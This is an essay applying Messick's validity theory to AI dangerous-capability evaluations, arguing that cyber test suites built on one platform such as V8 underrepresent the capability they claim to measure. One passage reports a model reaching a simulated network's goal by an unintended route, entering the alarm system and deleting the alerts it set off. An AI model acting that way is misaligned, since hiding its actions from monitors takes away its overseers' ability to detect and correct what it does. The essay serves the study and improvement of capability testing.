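# Can a test built on one language or platform measure a dangerous AI capability? Messick's theory of validity and construct underrepresentation

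## What does a dangerous-capability score claim, and how do test suites become narrow?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as writing software that breaks into other people's computers or guiding a novice through making a known chemical weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and the results help them decide which safeguards the model needs and who may use it. The tests usually cover much less than the conclusions people draw from them. An evaluator may give a model forty-one problems about a single piece of software and then report on the model's "cyber capability". Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, worried about this kind of inference long before language models existed. One of them, Samuel Messick, called the ability that a score is supposed to measure the *construct*,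 and called a test's failure to include important parts of that ability *construct underrepresentation*.

Dangerous-capability evaluations differ from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if it obeys a criminal. Dangerous-capability evaluations also differ, at least in aim, from benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which researchers compare models. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that evaluators should find out how much closer a model's performance brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has, and not just whether the model can finish a task. In practice the two kinds of test overlap, because dangerous-capability evaluations draw much of their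 material from benchmarks.

Developers do most of the testing. When a company releases a new model, it often publishes a long report such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in outside evaluators, including the research group METR, for others. The September card is the main example here because it describes its cyber tests in enough detail, although version 5.2 followed on 9 November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Governments also have institutes for this work, notably the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

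### The tasks, the score and the claim

One of the tests in Anthropic's card is ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built from 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript and WebAssembly programs in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model receives a version of V8 that still contains the flaw, along with the patch that repairs it. It then has up to 300 turns to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do what the software's designers meant to forbid. An automatic checker records how many of sixteen milestones the model reached. The lowest milestones amount to triggering the faulty code, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which means an attacker can run any instructions inside the V8 process.

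The *score* summarises those runs. Anthropic gave the model ten attempts at each flaw, five uninterrupted and five with a prompt to keep trying whenever the model gave up early. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 milestones in the uninterrupted runs and 12.61 in the prompted runs, and it produced a full exploit in 222 of the 410 runs.

The *claim* is much larger. Anthropic credits Mythos 5.1 with the "strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released", and places it in Tier 1, the lower of two risk tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model carries out cyber operations completely and autonomously, develops new offensive capabilities, and shows "adaptive persistence", roughly the ability to keep its hold on a system as circumstances change. Placing the model in either tier on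 the basis of 222 successes in 410 runs requires an argument that extends the V8 result to the *target domain*, the full range of tasks and settings that the claim is about.

"In Tier 1" also combines a rule-in claim, that the model has a certain capability somewhere in the target domain, with a rule-out claim, that it stays below the Tier 2 threshold throughout that domain. The tier definitions contain no cut-off score. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2 because it completed more and more tasks by itself, but had not yet seen it develop anything novel. The company makes decisions on other risks in the same way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the biology and autonomy thresholds in the November card as matters of feel, where the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and then it decides whether the model has crossed a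 line. He thinks most of these decisions come out well, but would like to know what number would have crossed the biology threshold.

A mistake about the tier would have mattered less than usual in this case because Anthropic added safeguards against offensive cyber use to the public version anyway. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that those safeguards catch.

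*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the gap between tasks and claim more clearly. UK AISI and CAISI plot each model's overall cyber capability on a scale where 400 points stand for a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. They based the other models' estimates on a larger number of tasks from several areas of cyber work. Because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements restricted them to a selection of tests, they estimated its "overall cyber capability" from ExploitBench alone, which covers 41 flaws in one JavaScript engine. They disclosed this and gave the estimate a wider confidence interval.

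They also had a result from a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier model with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 had also ranked above GLM-5.2 and below the leading American models on ExploitBench. The agreement gives some support for the order of these few models, but not for where any threshold is set.

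### What Anthropic's four cyber tests run on

*Language* here means a programming language, such as Python, C or JavaScript, not a human language such as English. A *platform* is the software environment that a task runs in. An app built for an iPhone will not run on an Android phone, even if the two versions look identical, because the platforms differ. An *attack surface* is the part of a system that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. The attack surface of a house includes its doors, its windows and any resident who might let a stranger in, but not the jewellery box upstairs. A *suite* is the whole set of tasks, environments and scoring rules used to produce a score or judgment.

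Anthropic reports four cyber tests for Mythos 5.1. ExploitBench runs entirely on V8. The test named Firefox 147 runs on SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent of V8. The model starts from 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had discovered, picks a promising one, and must turn it into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which JavaScript by itself does not permit. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic set up the engine without the process sandbox (the barrier that confines a compromised web page) or the browser's other outer defences, so the test does not involve an attack on the whole browser, as its name might suggest.

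OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test that shares its name with a Google project, covers far more programs, with roughly 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets an entry point and no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns 0.2 for a crash that involves a memory error, more as it gains control over what the program writes and where, and 1.0 for taking control of which instructions the program runs. Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials but reached 1.0 on only 17 targets.

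ExploitGym, a public benchmark from UC Berkeley and several partners, contains 869 known flaws: 502 in ordinary open-source programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Anthropic reports an improvement over Mythos 5 on this test too.

The card names languages only for the two browser engines, and those are the languages that the engines run. The flaws are mostly in the engines' own code. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to it, are chiefly a problem of C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. V8 and SpiderMonkey are written largely in C++, and the Linux kernel largely in C. A model that attacks V8 therefore writes JavaScript to exploit a mistake in C++ code. Flaws in a web shop written in Python or PHP tend to be quite different. For example, the shop may fail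 to check who is allowed to open a page, or its search box may let a visitor run commands on the database.

The four tests also overlap. Two of them contain only JavaScript engines, and one such engine, V8, supplies all of ExploitBench and about a fifth of ExploitGym. Google's OSS-Fuzz project is a source for both Anthropic's test of that name and part of ExploitGym. All four tests stop once the model controls a program, so the model never has to cross a network, evade a defender or keep a foothold. None of them tests the "adaptive persistence" in the definition of Tier 2.

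Other suites cover more of an attack. UK AISI combines narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through from beginning to end. But one range, "The Last Ones", has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Anthropic also has a test on another platform. In this test, SCONE-bench, a model tries to steal money from smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out funds). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published SCONE-bench results in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, but the benchmark is not among the four tests in the September card.

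A suite like this can cover few kinds of software and still matter to a very large number of people. Cheng and colleagues point out that V8 runs inside Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, the web views of Android apps, many servers, and desktop programs such as Slack and Discord. They argue similarly that ExploitGym's three classes of target cover large fractions of the world's most used software. V8's wide use is a good reason to test it, but it supports a claim about attacks on V8 better than one about cyber operations in general.

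### Why builders return to the same software

Anthropic's ExploitBench and Firefox results alone come from 660 runs, each a long series of attempts to break a program. Experts could not grade that many by hand for every new model. So a task needs an environment that the evaluator can rebuild exactly each time and an automated check that needs no human judgment.

When a flaw in a browser engine has been repaired, the code is available both with the flaw and with the patch. ExploitBench's checker tests the lower milestones by running the model's work on both versions and comparing the results. For the higher milestones, it repeats a challenge under several random memory layouts, so that a model cannot pass by reusing an address that happened to work once.

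Much of the rest comes from fuzzing, a method in which a program feeds malformed input to other software until something crashes. A crash found this way comes with the input that caused it, and for open-source software the matching code is available to compile, so most of a test item already exists. ExploitGym takes its tasks from archives of this sort, including Google's fuzzing reports for Chrome, the output of a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, and entries to a kernel-hacking contest. SCONE-bench was built in the same way, though for a very different platform. It takes a public collection of past thefts, replays the contracts in a local simulation, and uses the simulated takings as the score.

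A phone call that tricks a help desk into resetting a password leaves no such package behind, and neither does a badly configured office network. Test designers have to build tasks like these, as experts did for "The Last Ones".

Statisticians call choosing items because they are easy to get *convenience sampling*. A pollster who interviews people at the nearest railway station, for example, will hear too little from people who drive. Convenience only partly explains which tasks cyber suites contain. Difficulty also matters, since a test that every new model passes no longer separates them. Anthropic dropped an older benchmark, CyberGym, for this reason, and Cheng and colleagues recall that when Mythos Preview appeared in the spring of 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for it. That leaves tasks that are easy to grade but still hard to solve. Training may also bias the results.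 Musheno notes in the CSIS primer that AI training favours skills that are relatively easy to validate, such as coding. If so, developers train models most heavily on the same sort of task that evaluators find easiest to score, and a suite of such tasks could show a model at its best.

Convenience sampling is also common outside cybersecurity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 12.3% used only readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% used them in part. Only 17.1% involved any random sampling from a defined space of tasks. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions would not predict how well a model handles larger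 numbers.

The reviewers also found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Overall, about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition, about 37% had a contested one, and about 41% had a widely agreed one.

These percentages are approximate. Most papers had a single reviewer, and on the 46 that two people read, agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies develop and release without peer review, including Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests, so it is indirect evidence about dangerous-capability suites. Still, the two findings are related. A pollster at the railway station can look up how many people in the town drive, but someone who samples "cyber capability"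 from a fuzzing archive without first defining the term has no comparable way to check what is missing.

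## What did Messick mean by construct underrepresentation?

Psychologists had the same difficulty in the first half of the twentieth century with words like "intelligence" and "anxiety". Their tests produced numbers, but they disagreed about what the numbers measured and how to find out. Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, built his theory on several decades of attempts to settle these questions.

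### Three ways to defend a test

From about 1920 to 1950, people usually defended a test by showing that its scores correlated with something else. An employer, for example, would give applicants a test, later measure how well they did the job (the *criterion*), and check whether high scorers also worked well. Nobody had to know why the test worked. *Evaluating Test Validity*, Lorrie Shepard's 1993 history and critique of the field, quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford's view that a test is "valid for anything with which it correlates". But two things can correlate for a trivial reason. Shepard repeats a case from Robert Guion in which arm length correlated with speed at packing goods on an assembly line only because the examiners had seated people at an arbitrary distance from the materials.

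Testers had to justify school examinations differently, because the examiner cares about the tasks themselves. If a course covers ten topics, the exam should sample all ten, and experts can judge whether it does. Testers called this *content validity*. Some hoped to define a subject so exactly that they could draw questions from it at random, but according to Shepard this never worked for anything more complex than adding two-digit numbers.

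Neither defence helps much with a test of anxiety, because there is no complete list of anxious behaviour to sample from and no single outcome that everyone accepts as anxiety itself. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) set out a third approach, *construct validity*, which they had helped a committee of the American Psychological Association formulate. They argued that investigators need it whenever no criterion or universe of content fully defines the quality being measured.

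Cyber capability meets that condition. The obvious criterion would be the damage criminals do with a model's help, but evaluators want an answer before that damage happens. There is also no agreed list of everything a capable attacker can do.

### What a construct gets its meaning from

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating needs no further defence. But anyone who says that the questionnaire measures "anxiety proneness" has to consider other explanations for the correlation. For example, the questionnaire may pick out students with high academic ambitions, who take failure hardest.

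So the investigator collects more evidence. In the example, scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should have correlated with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws and predictions around a construct its *nomological network*. This network gives the construct its meaning, and the interpretation of the test's scores gains support as the predictions come true. Temperature, for example, began as a name for how hot things felt. The mercury thermometer roughly agreed with people's sense of touch but gave more regular results (the melting point of a material barely varied from one sample to the next), and scientists eventually trusted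 it more than touch.

They gave more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to predictions about similar ones. Another of their examples shows why. A psychologist builds an intelligence test and finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities are correlated. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then he tries a block puzzle with mimed instructions and finds that it reflects the same factor. His earlier tasks had relied so heavily on language that he mistook skill with words for the ability itself.

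High scores on a suite of browser engines could similarly come from knowledge of browser engines or from a much broader ability. An evaluator needs a different sort of task to tell which.

### One kind of validity

In practice, test makers treated content, criterion and construct validity as alternatives and picked whichever suited them. Guion called the three a "holy trinity". Another psychologist, Frank Landy, compared the habit to stamp collecting, as if test makers were pasting each test into one of three spaces.

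Messick argued that all validity is construct validity, and that evidence about content or criteria is part of the case for it. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, set out the theory in 214 pages. His 1989 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* became the standard reference, and Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gave a nine-page version. Cronbach and Meehl had proposed construct validation for cases where other methods fell short. Messick thought every test needed it, because the criterion a test is checked against also needs interpreting. If supervisors favour a certain sort of person in their ratings, a test may predict those ratings only because it shares the bias.

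Messick defined validity as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations people make of scores and the actions they base on them. Validity belongs to the meaning of the score and is "not a property of the test". Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences".

Whether ExploitBench is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Mythos 5.1's score is strong evidence that it can exploit known flaws in V8 when it has the patch. The same score is weaker evidence about its ability to attack a web shop, and weaker still about its ability to maintain access to a company's network.

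Messick wrote mainly about people, but he used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including in work samples and realistic simulations. He also accepted that scores could describe institutions and objects. A language model's record on a set of exploits therefore counts as a score in his sense.

Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, also distinguished assessing a performance for its own sake from using it as evidence of competence. A diving judge scores the dive itself, whereas a cyber evaluator cares about what happens to a copy of V8 on a test machine only as evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

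### Too narrow and too broad at once

Construct underrepresentation is one of two major threats to construct validity that Messick named. It occurs when an assessment "is too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". Shepard (2016) gives an example in a second article called *Evaluating test validity*. Suppose researchers want to know whether children learn to read better from lessons that teach only phonics, the matching of letters to sounds. They use a "reading test" that covers phonics and vocabulary but not comprehension. The children might do very well on it without being able to understand a paragraph.

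The same questions would be fine under the title "phonics and vocabulary test". The problem is that the current name covers more than the tasks do, and a tester can fix this by adding comprehension questions or by claiming to measure less.

*Construct-irrelevant variance*, the opposite threat, occurs when scores differ partly because of something outside the construct. Messick divided it into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A history exam with needlessly hard wording has irrelevant difficulty, because poor readers get lower marks than they deserve for their knowledge of history. A reading test has irrelevant easiness for a child who already knows the passage well.

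Both have close parallels in AI testing. A model may fail a hacking task because it refuses the request, because the tools are awkward, or because it runs out of turns. Any of these can make the score too low to reflect what the model could do. A benchmark of publicly known flaws can have the opposite problem, as with the familiar passage, because the model may have read about those flaws in training.

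Messick thought that realistic simulations needed particular care, because their settings contain clues that help people manage the complexity. For example, somebody has probably left a way through a simulated network built as a test, which is a clue that a model would not have when attacking a real network.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim, and Messick admitted that this was "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill at explaining mathematics may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that included it.

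Anthropic's ExploitBench results raise a similar problem. Mythos 5.1 did slightly better when a prompt told it to continue after it gave up early. Giving up early is an irrelevant difficulty if the claim is about what a criminal could achieve with the model, since the criminal can also tell it to continue. But if the claim is about a model that runs an operation by itself, persistence is part of the construct and the prompt makes the test too easy.

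Messick held that construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance both operate in every assessment. A V8 suite leaves out most other software, so it underrepresents cyber capability. It also rewards detailed knowledge of V8, some of which is useless anywhere else. If the score is meant to describe hacking in general, score differences that come from this V8-only knowledge are construct-irrelevant variance. An evaluator who finds either fault therefore learns little about whether to trust the score until they know how large the fault is and whether it affects the claim.

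### Six aspects of one judgment

Messick distinguished six aspects of construct validity to help testers look for such faults. He meant them as considerations within a single judgment, not as six new types of validity.

The *content* aspect concerns the boundaries of the domain and whether the tasks cover its important parts. Messick suggested studying the work itself, for example by analyzing what people do in a job. But "important" can mean what practitioners do most often or what sets experts apart, and these usually call for different tasks. Ordinary criminals can do a lot with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, while few people can write an exploit for a browser engine. A suite made entirely of V8 flaws is therefore easier to defend as a test of rare expertise than as a sample of what attackers do. Its builders would need to say which they intend and what their one platform leaves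 out.

The *substantive* aspect concerns the processes that produce the answers. Besides expert judgment about which skill a task requires, Messick wanted evidence that people use that skill when they do the task. Testers can time each step, for example, or ask people to think aloud. With a model, an evaluator can read the transcript of a run to see whether the model worked out how a flaw corrupts memory or reproduced a published exploit. The transcript is an imperfect guide, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

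The *structural* aspect concerns scoring. A tester should combine results in the same way that the parts of the ability combine. Messick pointed out that a total score on an algebra placement test lets students make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another, which may place them poorly if the next course needs both. A network attack is an extreme case, because an intruder who cannot get past the first machine gains nothing from being skilled enough to break into the tenth. Anyone who averages the results of a hacking test into one score has to explain why success at one stage should make up for failure at another.

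A suite built on a single language or platform needs the most evidence on the *generalizability* aspect of validity. Messick considered this aspect central to what a score means, because the correlation between the tested tasks and other tasks in the domain determines how broadly the score can be interpreted. If all the tasks in a coding test are in Python, the evaluator needs to know how well the scores predict similar work in C or Rust. For a test built on V8, the evaluator might compare the scores with results on the Linux kernel or a web shop.

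Messick understood why testers often cannot answer this question. Realistic tasks take so long that testing in depth leaves less time to test broadly. Likewise, long attempts on V8 leave less time and money for testing other platforms.

The *external* aspect concerns how scores relate to other measures. They should agree with other measures of the same construct (*convergent* evidence) and agree less with measures of different constructs (*discriminant* evidence). Shepard describes a school-readiness test whose makers said it measured "developmental maturity". It correlated 0.64 with a set of developmental tasks, but Kaufman found in 1971 that it also correlated 0.61 with an intelligence test. These figures are so close that the label "maturity" is hard to defend. An evaluator should likewise check whether a hacking score correlates more closely with other hacking scores than with scores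 in ordinary programming. If it does not, the score could still predict hacking well, but "cyber capability" might be the wrong name for what it measures.

The *consequential* aspect covers the effects, intended or not, of interpreting and using the scores. Suppose a company releases a model with light safeguards because the model did badly on a V8 test, and the model then helps people attack hospital databases. An investigator would ask whether the company misjudged the model because the test did not cover databases.

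Messick accepted that a tester may have to do without some of the evidence on the six aspects, but he expected the tester to argue that the omission is defensible.

### Two meanings of "representative"

Messick connected the content and substantive aspects through two senses of the word "representative". In the sense he took from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, a test is representative when its tasks are a good sample of the tasks and contexts in the domain. In the sense cognitive psychologists use, a test is representative when it faithfully models the real activity, so that test takers go through the processes the real work requires.

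A test can cover a field's topics well without requiring the processes used in real work. For example, a multiple-choice quiz might touch on every topic in computer security without requiring anyone to break into anything. ExploitBench has nearly the opposite problem, because the model has to build an exploit that works against real code, but all the code comes from one program. UK AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires a wider range of steps, but it has no active defenders, so it does not require the constant caution that a real intruder might need.

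It is easy to mistake a realistic test for a broad one. A model taking control of a real browser engine is more impressive than its quiz results, and is better evidence that it can turn a flaw into an attack. But this gives no extra information about the kinds of software the evaluator left out.

### Consequences and the four-cell matrix

Including consequences was the most controversial part of Messick's theory. In 1989 he summarised the theory in a table that became known as his matrix. The columns separate interpreting a score from using it, and the rows separate two grounds for justifying the test.

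| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and usefulness for the purpose |
| **Consequences** | Values implied by the interpretation | Social consequences |

For a V8 test, the top row would hold the evidence that success reflects cyber capability and that knowing this helps a company choose safeguards. The bottom left cell is about the values a label carries. In Messick's example, psychologists could describe the same behaviour as "flexibility versus rigidity" or as "confusion versus consistency", and readers would think differently of the people who scored high. "Offensive capability" and "skill at security research" could likewise describe the same ExploitBench results. The bottom right cell is about what happens when people act on the score.

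Some measurement specialists objected that this put too much into one concept. Messick replied in 1995 that he was not adding values to validity, because they had always been part of what scores mean and how people use them, and that it was better to make them explicit. He also held that bad consequences count against the validity of a test's use only when they come from a fault such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If the company with the hospital databases had tested the model on databases, measured the danger correctly and released the model anyway, Messick would have called that a policy problem.

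American courts had already pushed testers to think about how tests are used. Shepard recalls *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests might have measured intelligence, but they had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they were related to job performance.

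The argument continued after Messick's death in 1998. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much simpler definition: a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. In 2016, Gregory Cizek argued for separating the validation of what a score means from the justification of how it is used.

Shepard agreed with Messick about consequences but disliked his matrix. Her 1993 review warned that testers would start in the first cell, with the meaning of the score, and never reach the consequences. It was also unclear whether "construct validity" was the name of one cell or of the whole theory. Messick had said that the cells overlapped, and his 1995 version printed construct validity in all four. Shepard was blunter in 2016, when she wrote that "Messick's matrix was a mistake". Messick had wanted to unify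 validity, but his matrix gave others new ways to divide it. By 2016 Cizek was dividing it roughly along the line between the columns, and Paul Newton and Stuart Shaw along the line between the rows.

Shepard's other complaint is more serious for anyone who wants to use the theory. Messick's 1989 chapter runs to about 100 dense pages and describes validation as a process that never ends. Shepard feared that testers would find the task so large that they would offer "a little bit of evidence" of any type and stop. The theory lists many things that could be wrong with a test but gives little help in deciding which to investigate first. Every assessment underrepresents its construct to some extent, so pointing out that a V8 suite does so is a weak criticism on its own.

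Shepard proposed that testers begin by asking what a testing practice claims to do, then look for the evidence that claim most needs. She drew on Michael Kane's argument-based approach, in which testers write out the assumptions that lead from a score to a decision and check the doubtful ones. In 2016 she added that testers who can run only one or two studies should test the most significant claims instead of collecting whatever data are easiest to get. To support Anthropic's placement of Mythos 5.1 below Tier 2, a test on a defended network, where the model had to keep its foothold while someone tried to remove it, would be more useful than a third JavaScript engine, though the engine would be more convenient.

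## What does the theory predict for a suite built on one language or platform?

Messick described how scores go wrong when a test covers only part of its construct, which is enough to work out what to expect from a narrow cyber suite. He never wrote about AI and gave no numerical predictions, so his work can't be used to calculate how much to lower a V8 score before treating it as a measure of cyber capability. The predictions below are inferences from his theory, and he might have drawn them differently.

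Suppose that cyber capability consisted of skill on just four equally important attack surfaces, and that someone had tested two models on all four with tasks of similar difficulty. The scores in this invented example are percentages of tasks solved.

| | Browser engine | Kernel | Web applications | Office network | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
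| Model B | 20 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 90 |

Now take an evaluator who has only the browser-engine tasks, and so sees 60 for Model A and 20 for Model B.

### Four predictions

Both numbers are accurate if the evaluator calls them scores for attacking browser engines. So Messick's theory implies that a narrow suite's score can be valid for a narrower construct, named after what the builders sampled. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that solves Olympiad problems can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. It takes far more evidence to show that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a benchmark because it fails to measure reasoning, when it could still support a smaller claim.

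CVE-Bench, one of the tests in the system card for OpenAI's coding model *GPT-5.3-Codex*, consists of flaws in open-source web applications. OpenAI therefore treats the result as only a limited measure of overall cyber risk.

If the evaluator reads the browser score as a measure of general cyber capability, the score can be too high or too low. Model A's 60 is ten points above its mean, and Model B's 20 is twenty points below its mean. No standard correction would fix both errors, because the direction of the error depends on whether the builders happened to sample something the model is good at.

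Leaving luck aside, however, a model's highest score on the surfaces in a suite cannot exceed its highest score across the whole domain, so a narrow suite can underestimate this figure but not overestimate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing in general: the worst behaviour that testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. It suggests ways to reduce the bias, such as testing versions of a model without its trained refusals. These help on the surfaces that evaluators test, but not on a surface with no tasks, where even a model that never refuses gets no score.

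The order of the models can also change between platforms. Model A leads by 40 points on browser engines but trails by 50 on web applications. The order changes only if some models do relatively better on some platforms than on others, which is called a *model-by-platform interaction*. A difference in difficulty alone would not change it, because Model A would keep its lead if web tasks were twenty points easier for every model. A ranking from one platform should therefore hold fairly well on others when the interaction is small compared with the gaps between the models.

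Finally, skill specific to the platform should enter the score as construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose Model A's developer trains it hard on V8, and its browser score rises from 60 to 80 while its scores on the other three surfaces don't change. The evaluator sees a gain of 20 points, but the mean across the four surfaces has risen by only five. Messick recommended checking whether training changes scores in the way it should change the construct. An evaluator could train a copy of a model on V8 material and then retest it on the kernel and on web applications. If all the scores rose by similar amounts, the training would have improved something general, and the worry about V8-only skill would be mostly wrong for those platforms.

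All four predictions are about what can happen, which makes them hard to refute. If two models each had level scores across the table, there would be no error and no change of order, but that would not refute Messick's theory. Results from several platforms can show how large these effects are. If scores on different platforms are closely correlated, the theory may be true but make little difference to decisions.

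### Why one success can be enough and one failure cannot

One genuine example is enough to prove a rule-in claim. If Model B breaks into a web application, it can break into web applications, whatever it does elsewhere. But a rule-out claim covers the whole domain. A typical one, from *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper on how developers might justify releasing a model, is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic deployment setting".

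The same paper lists the assumptions behind such a claim, including that the testers are about as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a task sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failure sets no upper bound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

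That failure came from poor *elicitation* (getting a model to show what it can do), which is a separate problem from poor coverage. Better tools might raise Model B's score of 20 on browser engines, but an evaluator with no web tasks would still miss its 90 on web applications.

Rule-in claims have limits too, because a success counts only if it comes from the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI found two cases where GPT-5.3-Codex got through a simulated network by a route the designers had not intended. In one, it found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. This took real skill, but a different skill from the one the scenario was supposed to test.

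The claim must also be narrow enough for one success to support. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines "Critical" capability, the highest level in the company's framework, by two criteria. A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. One exploit for V8 would not establish the first criterion, which requires exploits in many systems. To rule out Critical capability, OpenAI would have to show that the model meets neither criterion.

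In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, an unreleased model, and tightened security around it while testing continued. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, without having determined that the model needed them. Both companies treated being unable to rule out a capability as a reason to add safeguards. This is a sensible way to use incomplete tests, especially since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had concluded that current tests could not generally rule out a harmful capability.

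An evaluator can make a rule-out claim easier to defend by narrowing it. For example, the claim that no amateur could use a model to attack a browser needs much less coverage than the claim that nobody could use it to attack anything. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably get more dangerous work out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a large state's intelligence service can.

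Other kinds of evidence can also help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests to argue that a model lacked certain abilities. Safety engineers in other fields combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment when they argue that a dangerous failure cannot occur.

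### How often would a random suite miss the danger?

Suppose that a target domain has N attack surfaces and that a model is dangerous on k of them. An evaluator picks n surfaces at random and tests only those. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator could make C(N, n) different selections, and C(N−k, n) of these contain no dangerous surface. The chance of missing all k is therefore

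C(N−k, n) / C(N, n).

If two of ten surfaces are dangerous, an evaluator who tests one at random has an 80% chance of missing both. If the evaluator tests three, the chance that all three are harmless is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%. The table gives the chance of missing every dangerous surface in other cases with ten surfaces.

| Dangerous surfaces | Test 1 | Test 3 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
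| 2 | 80% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model is dangerous on two of the ten surfaces, the evaluator has to test eight before the chance of missing both falls below 5%. Adding tasks on a surface already tested doesn't lower that chance, because n counts surfaces. The bottom row shows the best case for a narrow suite. If one general ability makes a model dangerous on every surface or on none, testing one surface is enough.

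The 80% is the chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous on two surfaces, not the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be harmless everywhere or dangerous on exactly two surfaces. A clean result on one random surface lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 44%, and clean results on five lower it to 18%.

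The formula also assumes that a test always detects a danger on the surface it covers. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing more realistically by including sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect a given level of danger. If each test had an independent 80% chance of detecting a danger on its surface, an evaluator who tested three surfaces would miss both dangers 56% of the time, up from 47%. Testing all ten would still miss both 4% of the time.

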